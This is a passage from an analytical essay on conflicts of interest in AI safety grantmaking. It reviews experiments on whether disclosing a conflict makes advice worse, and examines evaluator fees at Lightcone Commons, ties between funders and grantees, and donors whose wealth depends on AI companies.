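Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who read the warning discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase. They made larger errors and earned less, though the difference in earnings was only borderline significant.

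The average guess after a disclosure was almost exactly right only because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. Individual guesses were further off because some estimators corrected far too much and others hardly at all.

Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and a more familiar subject, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew what comparable homes had sold for, kept the same partner throughout, and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose it and $255,000 when they did, while advisers without one suggested about $204,000 either way.

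The published version, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), has partly held up. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found little or no evidence that it made recipients less accurate, but when she combined the two studies, recipients earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on recipients.

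Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe two possible reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate it to compensate, although a smaller group toned their advice down. Advisers may also feel that warning listeners frees them from some of their duty to be fair, an effect called moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure had come first.

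Suppose our researcher's project deserves a 5 and the fund supports anything that scores at least 6. If her housemate doesn't disclose that they live together, he gives the project 5.5 and the fund rejects it. If he does disclose it, he feels free to give the project 7.5, his colleagues subtract 1, and she gets the grant with a score of 6.5.

### When refusing looks like an accusation

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they don't trust. In another experiment that Loewenstein and his co-authors describe, people chose between two rolls of a die, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the person they advised picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 per cent of people took it if the adviser's interest stayed secret, and 81 per cent took it if the adviser disclosed that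 interest.

People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain attribute part of this discomfort to a fear that rejecting the advice will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. They found the problem with non-financial conflicts too, so it is relevant to friendships.

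This could be a serious problem in a small fund. Suppose a manager says that he lives with an applicant and thinks her project is excellent. If a colleague then votes no, the colleague may seem to be saying that he can't judge his friends honestly. If he hadn't mentioned that they live together, the colleague could have disagreed about the project without seeming to say this.

Loewenstein and his co-authors report that people followed bad advice less often when they could decide in private or had time to think first. It also helped when an outside source told them about the conflict without the adviser's knowledge. A fund can easily arrange a secret ballot and a day's delay. Secret warnings are less practical and are unlikely to improve trust between colleagues.

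### When people can avoid the conflict

In most of these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) showed that the results can reverse when advisers can avoid it. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it and earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the truth.

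In the first experiment, 97 advisers had a conflict of interest they couldn't refuse. They overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 without disclosure and 92 with it. The share of accurate estimates was also lower with disclosure, at 13 per cent rather than 27.5, though chance could plausibly explain that drop.

In the next experiment, 101 advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger one for a gross overestimate, which created a conflict of interest. When nobody would find out, 63 per cent chose the larger payment. When they had to disclose their choice, 33 per cent did. The average overstatement was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Most of those who refused the larger payment gave an ethical reason, and refusing it cost them money on average.

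A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, tested whether disclosure had to be mandatory. The share who accepted the conflict was 39 per cent with no disclosure, 16 per cent with mandatory disclosure and 23 per cent with voluntary disclosure. Advisees in the voluntary group learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas a missing conflict statement on a grant page is much easier to overlook.

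A grantmaker may act differently if he knows that others will hear about his conflicts of interest. He can't choose his siblings, and he may have met his closest friends years before they applied, but he can decide whether to move in with a grantee, accept a favour from her, or pass her next application to a colleague. Disclosure would do little to discourage a tie that the funder wants, such as Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which was a main purpose of the grant.

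People may also accept conflicts because a field has few experts without them. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, reports that nearly 70 per cent of the task force revising psychiatry's main diagnostic manual had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57 per cent for the previous edition. The psychiatrists' association had adopted a new conflict policy between the two editions. The rise doesn't show that the policy failed, since ties might have grown even faster without it.

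### Disclosure inside a grant committee

Disclosure may work better for fund managers than for students guessing the value of coins for a stranger. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased. She argues that it reminds people what is expected of them in their role. Among lay people playing advisers, it tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they thought self-interest was normal, and to reduce it in medical advice, where they thought the patient should come first. A manager who believes the fund should come before his friends may therefore become more careful when he declares a tie to an applicant.

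Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the experiments that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional. Their objection applies at least as well to grants. The housemate probably believes that our researcher is as good as he says, so a reminder to be honest won't help the housemate much, and his colleagues will see no sign of deceit to make them wary.

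Colleagues can ask someone else for advice, which most participants in these experiments couldn't do. But Loewenstein and his co-authors say that, in the house-price research, a second opinion helped people discount conflicted advice only under near-perfect conditions. Listeners had to know that one adviser had a conflict and the other didn't, the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased, and both opinions had to arrive together.

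A fund can meet most of these conditions by finding a reader without ties to the applicant, telling the committee that the reader has none, and showing both assessments at once. It can't make a friend's bias obvious, because a generous score is defensible when evidence is thin. In many funds the friend also speaks first, because he is the one who knows the work.

Advisers may also behave differently when they know someone else will check. In *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that the mere availability of a second opinion made advisers more biased. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor, and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get. A colleague with nine minutes for each application may offer only a poor second opinion, and the housemate would know it. Paying an outside probe specialist for a day's reading would be much closer to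 the kind of second opinion that reduced bias.

Disclosure can also lead colleagues to discount a friend who is right. If a project deserves a 6 and the applicant's housemate gives it a 6, the applicant loses the grant when colleagues subtract a point for friendship. According to *Biased advice*, disclosure may hurt lay people when the conflicted advice is actually unbiased, but it helps them when they can also consult an adviser without a conflict. Access to the unconflicted adviser affected their performance more than anything else. A fund that has a competent reader without ties should therefore worry less about how much to discount the friend's score.

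Donors reading a grant page have fewer ways than a committee to correct for a disclosed conflict of interest. They usually see the decision after the fund has made it, and they can't question the manager or commission another review. Patients who receive disclosures by post are in a similar position. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment in which such letters taught patients about their doctors' financial ties. The paper concludes that disclosure is no cure-all if the aim is for patients to allow for possible bias in their decisions.

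But if a fund publishes its ties for several years, a donor can look for a pattern across grants, such as managers' friends repeatedly getting money for projects that produce nothing, and give elsewhere. She doesn't have to correct for each tie separately. None of these experiments measured that use of disclosure. A confidential register would preserve the same evidence, but the fund would have to let somebody independent read it.

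## Funders and evaluators with a stake in the outcome

The housemate who judges our researcher has a tie to one applicant, but other people who decide on safety grants have a stake in almost every decision they make. Some evaluators earn a percentage of the money they direct, and several run organisations that also need grants. Some donors hold shares in the AI companies that safety researchers study and criticise.

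### How Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators

At Lightcone Commons, evaluators receive 2 per cent of any money that funders give on their recommendation, and the platform receives another 3 per cent. Funders pay both fees on top of their grants, at lower rates if they give a lot. If funders gave all of a $20 million round on evaluators' recommendations and paid the full rates, the evaluators would share $400,000 and the platform would receive $600,000. Lightcone Commons expects evaluators to earn a little less than they would in industry, but more than in almost any other non-profit work.

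A 2 per cent fee gives an evaluator a reason to attract as much money as possible, but not to favour friends over strangers, since she earns the same either way. Habryka tells funders that their main job is to work out which evaluators to trust, and at what point each evaluator's recommendations stop being worth funding. The evaluator usually knows that point best. If her list has $1 million of excellent projects followed by $1 million of mediocre ones, admitting it could cost her $20,000 in fees. The funder then has to rely on someone who gains by sounding confident, just as the evaluator does with applicants.

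An evaluator's fee doesn't depend on her effort either. If she directs $2.5 million, she earns $50,000, which is $1,000 an hour for 50 hours of work or $200 an hour for 250. Funders may notice thin work, since they can read most of what evaluators write, but the platform doesn't require evaluators to explain their rankings, only encourages it. A flat fee would remove the temptation to oversell, but also some of the reward for winning funders' trust through careful work.

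### Evaluators who need grants too

Six of the seven evaluators whom Habryka named at launch run, founded or hold a senior post at an organisation that could seek philanthropic money. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it. Yafah Edelman is chief strategy officer of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the platform.

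The sixth is Zvi Mowshowitz, who founded Balsa Research, a small group campaigning against an American law that restricts shipping between US ports. The first part of his December 1 blog post, *Giving Tuesday* (2026), is Balsa's appeal for $650,000. He promised to follow it with his own recommendations for donors, focusing on Lightcone Commons. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year, though it raised $280,000 in 2025.

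The connection is obvious to readers, and the appeal discloses failures, including around $60,000 that Balsa spent on two teams of academics who have yet to produce meaningful results. But a donor who trusts Mowshowitz's judgement of other people's projects may well give to his own for the same reason, and few applicants are introduced to donors this way.

The launch announcement doesn't bar evaluators from recommending their own organisations. A funder would easily spot an evaluator who ranked her employer first, but would find it harder to interpret two evaluators ranking each other's organisations highly. They may sincerely admire each other's work, and both organisations can benefit even if the evaluators made no deal. The funder could check how evaluators with no organisation of their own rank the same two groups, but only one of the seven evaluators named at launch fits that description.

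Evaluators also read their competitors' applications, which may include unpublished plans and budgets. An evaluator who ranks a competitor low leaves more money for everyone else, including her own organisation. The competitor can't object, because the platform doesn't normally show evaluations to applicants. But someone who runs a similar organisation may be the first to notice that a budget makes no sense.

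### One founder, several jobs

Habryka is an evaluator himself and personally selects the others, except those funders bring with them. He will probably pick people whose thinking he respects, so even honest evaluators may share his blind spots.

His staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's own preferences. The ratings could matter a great deal, since an evaluator who can't read every application will probably start with those with the most stars.

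Habryka also talks to each new funder on an introductory call. He can remove a funder from a round if repeated changes to the funders' plans stop it from being settled, though he thinks this is very unlikely. Lightcone's non-profit can refuse to handle a particular grant, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly.

Lightcone Infrastructure also raises money for itself. It raised $238,000 through Manifund, including $135,000 from four of the site's regrantors. The wealthy donors whom Habryka advises on using the platform could therefore also support his organisation.

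Two donors accounted for about 60 per cent of the money on the platform's provisional list for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, offered about $5 million, and would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Lightcone therefore has a strong reason to produce a round that these two men like, whatever other people think of it.

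### What protects the funders

Funders have considerable protection against these conflicts. Before they commit any money, they can read every application and almost all the evaluations, and they can leave at any time. The platform shows them where their money would go if they followed a particular evaluator. They can also ignore Habryka's evaluators and choose projects themselves or bring in someone they already trust.

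The value of this protection depends on how much time a funder has. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for someone who doesn't yet trust any of the evaluators, and about 50 hours for someone who wants to choose projects directly. A funder who brings her own evaluator might need only two or three hours. At the usual 2 per cent, an independent evaluator would cost a donor giving away $5 million $100,000, enough to pay for serious work, while a donor giving $100,000 would pay $2,000, which might cover a couple of days.

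By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and published a report on what it funded. A list of grants can show whether an evaluator's organisation received money. To judge whether it received too much, a reader would also need to know who recommended it and where evaluators with no connection to it had ranked it. By default, funders and evaluators on the platform can see those rankings, but applicants can't.

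### The Long-Term Future Fund's last $3.7 million

Habryka was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund when it sent some of its remaining money through his platform. The outgoing managers kept control of about $2.8 million. They planned to put roughly $2 million of it into the first Commons round, and the other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh argued that donors had trusted these particular managers, so the same people should choose the last grants. Splitting the money would also keep them from lowering their standards to spend it all. The Commons could handle the payments and share costs with other funders, and applicants who had agreed to share their applications didn't need to apply again.

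But the managers were also sending the money to places where they had other roles. Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators at the Commons, and Parikh was going to advise the Transformative AI Fund. At the usual rates, the managers' fund would have paid about $100,000 in fees on its $2 million, and some of that could have gone to the managers themselves. Lightcone waived both fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict.

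Even without the fees, an early $2 million is useful to a new platform. It helps attract other funders, and it counted towards the $10 million that Tallinn wanted others to contribute. The rest of the provisional list came to about $12 million, so Tallinn's condition could be met without the Long-Term Future Fund, but the extra $2 million gave Lightcone a larger margin in case other funders withdrew.

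Biased grants could still cost far more than the fees, as the commenter who replied to the announcement suspected. If loyalty to friends and former colleagues moved $300,000 of the $2 million from better projects to worse ones, the loss would be three times what the waiver saved. Anyone with access to the accounts can confirm that Lightcone charged no fee, but finding out whether $300,000 went to the wrong projects would require assessing both the funded and unfunded projects.

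### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

The donors' own wealth may create a much larger conflict of interest. When EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, it cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. She expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make the transition to advanced AI go well.

Some of this money will belong to staff at Anthropic. The company filed for a stock market listing in late October 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192*, and had gone public by late November. A listing makes it much easier for staff to sell shares and donate the proceeds. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement described strong interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. Most of that money was still to come, and nobody yet knows how the new donors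 will treat critics of the companies that made them rich.

Existing funders may also have a financial stake in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that a lot of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. (In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid Austin Chen and two colleagues $200,000 to build Manifold, a forecasting site.) Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10 per cent, and that their own guess would have been higher if anything.

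If donors gave in proportion to their wealth, a safety organisation that receives $10 million a year from holders of AI shares would receive only $2 million a year after such a crash. Such an organisation benefits when AI companies prosper, even if no donor asks it for a favour. Another person Chen consulted suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

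A donor's stake can also affect individual grants. Suppose a donor owns $100 million of shares in an AI company and is considering a $1 million grant to a campaign for tighter regulation. She thinks the campaign has a 1 per cent chance of producing a law that would halve the company's value. On average, the grant would reduce the value of her shares by $500,000, bringing its total cost to her to $1.5 million.

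If she had promised 80 per cent of the shares to charity, $400,000 of the expected loss would come out of her future giving and only $100,000 out of what she planned to keep. She would be less tempted to protect her own fortune, but she might still talk herself out of the grant by reasoning that the shares could pay for better grants later.

### Karnofsky's account of his conflict

Karnofsky has written publicly that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. They were engaged when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. He reported that she had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares.

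At the time he was exploring work on safety standards for AI companies. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice, or even avoid the subject. He pointed out that much of the advice would come from AI company employees, who had a more direct conflict than he did, and he didn't think anyone could exclude them.

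He later moved to a role with no authority over grants, partly because he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from more clarity about his part in its funding decisions. Someone asked whether his influencing national policy would be even more worrying, since he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plans to sell or give away all her shares, and that the decision was hers. The shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also doubted that doing so would reduce his conflict of interest much, because nobody married to the company's president could claim to be impartial.

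That last argument is convincing about how he looks to others but weaker about his actual judgement, because a large fortune could sway him in addition to his marriage, and selling the shares would remove that influence. His public positions were better evidence about his judgement. He had said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

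Outsiders can check what he has advocated in public, whereas most conflicts of interest give them less to check. But a broad position is weaker evidence of how he would choose between particular safety measures. Someone married to an AI executive could sincerely favour a pause and still judge too favourably the regulations that her company would find easy to follow.

Karnofsky dealt with the conflict much as a recused fund manager would, by giving up authority over grants. He could still influence people through argument, and said they would have to decide for themselves how much allowance to make for his conflict.

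### Will donors pay for criticism?

Our researcher might use her probe to find that an Anthropic model lies in ways the company had missed. She might then need follow-up funding from someone who works at Anthropic or owns its shares. The donor could be delighted, since many people join a safety-minded company to find such problems. But a donor who thought the result was exaggerated would find it hard to tell whether loyalty to the company had affected that view.

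There is some encouraging evidence that donors will fund work that could hurt their investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, recommended about $1.6 million in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. If Chen is right about Tallinn's investments, the institute's success would probably cost him money. But this is only one donor, and his giving is unusually broad. Funding opposition to the whole industry is also different from funding work that could embarrass one company, especially one where the donor has friends.

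The Commons has an advantage here because funders who like a critical project can pay for it even if everyone with AI shares declines to. However, those funders then have less money left for everything else.

Donors to a pooled fund have no veto either, but they can stop giving. A manager who hopes for $5 million from an AI company's employees next year has a reason to avoid upsetting them. He might reject a project critical of the company, telling himself it was divisive or badly timed, without the donors ever asking him to. An outsider would struggle to detect this, because the applicant would receive an ordinary rejection.

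Grantees can avoid some conflicts of interest by refusing money. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, depends on a reputation for neutrality. One member of its staff, who did not work on strategy, said it avoided funding from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, so as not to appear to have a conflict. The same person thought Karnofsky's marriage was probably a bigger concern than the money. A researcher who needs $80,000 to live on can seldom turn down a grant for such reasons.

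In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of people who test AI models. He argues that the guidelines let donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, and that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. To illustrate what the guidelines would permit, he invents an evaluator with nearly every possible tie to the company being tested, including a sister there who offers him a job. The example doesn't establish how often real evaluators have such ties.

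Grant evaluators could have the same ties. Habryka hoped to recruit Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, for the Commons, among others. A funder could take Shah's job into account, but would have much more trouble allowing for an independent evaluator's hope of working at an AI company next year, because that evaluator owns no shares in the company and receives no salary from it.

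### When the company is the donor

AI companies also fund alignment research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute announced 60 grantees.

An intermediary like this can protect researchers from the company if the company has no say in who gets the money. Our researcher would then owe her grant to the institute and could criticise OpenAI more freely. The institute would still have to think about its next budget, since OpenAI might again supply about a fifth of it. Having several donors helps, because the institute could lose OpenAI's contribution and still keep almost 80 per cent of its money.

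The OpenAI Foundation gives mostly smaller sums to community groups through its People-First AI Fund. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the fund is giving $50 million to 163 American non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each. These are not safety grants, but the foundation has anticipated the criticism that they could oblige grantees to become OpenAI's customers. It says grantees are free to use any AI tool or none. The grants are also not tied to particular projects.

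Grantees who are free to avoid a company's products are not necessarily free to criticise the company. One of the fund's three priorities is community journalism and media. A local newspaper could spend its grant investigating OpenAI, and the foundation would have little ground to complain under its own terms. But the editor might worry about the paper's next application. A grant for several years, with no expectation of renewal, would reduce that worry.

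### Funders' reports on themselves

Donors to a fund learn about its record largely from the people who run it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for 2022 and early 2023, Bergal and colleagues were often frank about their own decisions. Linchuan Zhang, for example, felt shaky about the $200,000 grant to Manifold when he recommended it. He later felt very good about it, but by June 2023 he was more confused about its value, partly because money for such projects had grown scarcer.

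Habryka wrote in the same report that the fund's support for the alignment researcher Alex Turner was probably among its best grants of recent years. He had long been unexcited by the directions Turner chose, but thought Turner had produced more insight than he expected. This praise is more believable than praise for a project he had always liked, because Turner's work proved him partly wrong. Habryka also discussed a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, a more mathematical researcher, and admitted that he had engaged relatively little with her central work and was relying mostly on other people's opinions.

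This candour makes the report more useful, but the managers still chose which grants to discuss at length, and they were trying to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. They also estimated that 28 per cent of the fund's earlier grants in 2022 would have fallen short of the higher standard it adopted when it had less money. That figure came from the managers' own scores and does not measure how many of those projects failed.

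The fund was not very independent of its donors either. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of its money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Bergal. She said that her views were her own and that a grant from the fund did not improve anyone's chances with Open Philanthropy. The fund said it wanted to become more independent, and as a temporary step Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors' gifts two to one. Open Philanthropy would therefore supply two-thirds of the money raised this way, a larger share than it had provided in 2022. The matching could make the fund more independent only if it attracted small donors who kept giving after it ended.

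Self-assessment is also a problem when funders test their own forecasts. Open Philanthropy's investigators, for example, scored their own earlier predictions when they considered renewing a grant. Suppose an investigator gave each of 20 predictions an 80 per cent chance of coming true. Twelve clearly came true, four clearly didn't, and four were debatable. She looks perfectly calibrated if she counts the debatable ones as successes, for a success rate of 80 per cent, but badly overconfident if she counts them as failures, which lowers the rate to 60 per cent. She knows the grants best, but a colleague who doesn't know which forecasts were hers would have less reason to be generous.

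Outside evaluators can help, but few have looked at safety funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when recommending where to give. On its page about EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund, it says this verdict does not cover the new fund, which has different managers and a narrower remit. It lists that fund as a programme it supports but does not yet recommend.

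Giving What We Can treats the seed grant as a good sign, because the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave up about $1 million that they could have used for their own grants. That was a real sacrifice, but Parikh advises the new fund and the same charity houses both funds, so the managers' support is more like a colleague's recommendation than an independent assessment. Giving What We Can also has a favourable view of such funds to begin with, since it believes that pooled funds run by specialists are generally the best way for donors to reduce catastrophic risks.

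It hopes to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once the fund has a record to review. By then the fund will have been making grants for only about half a year. An evaluator could examine how quickly the fund replies and how well it explains its choices, but most of the funded projects will be too young to judge. Even after two years, Sempere could learn little about some of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants.

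Until then, donors will depend mainly on the fund's own quarterly reports. EA Funds asks people to judge the fund by these reports instead of its launch announcement. It plans to include impact assessments, performance figures and accounts of "representative" grants. Applicants can check some of this, because they know how long they waited for an answer.

The choice of representative grants is harder to check. If the fund makes 40 grants and ten go well, it could fill a report with five successes without saying anything false. Five grants drawn at random would include between one and two successes on average. An outsider could draw the grants, and the fund could replace any private grant with the next one drawn.
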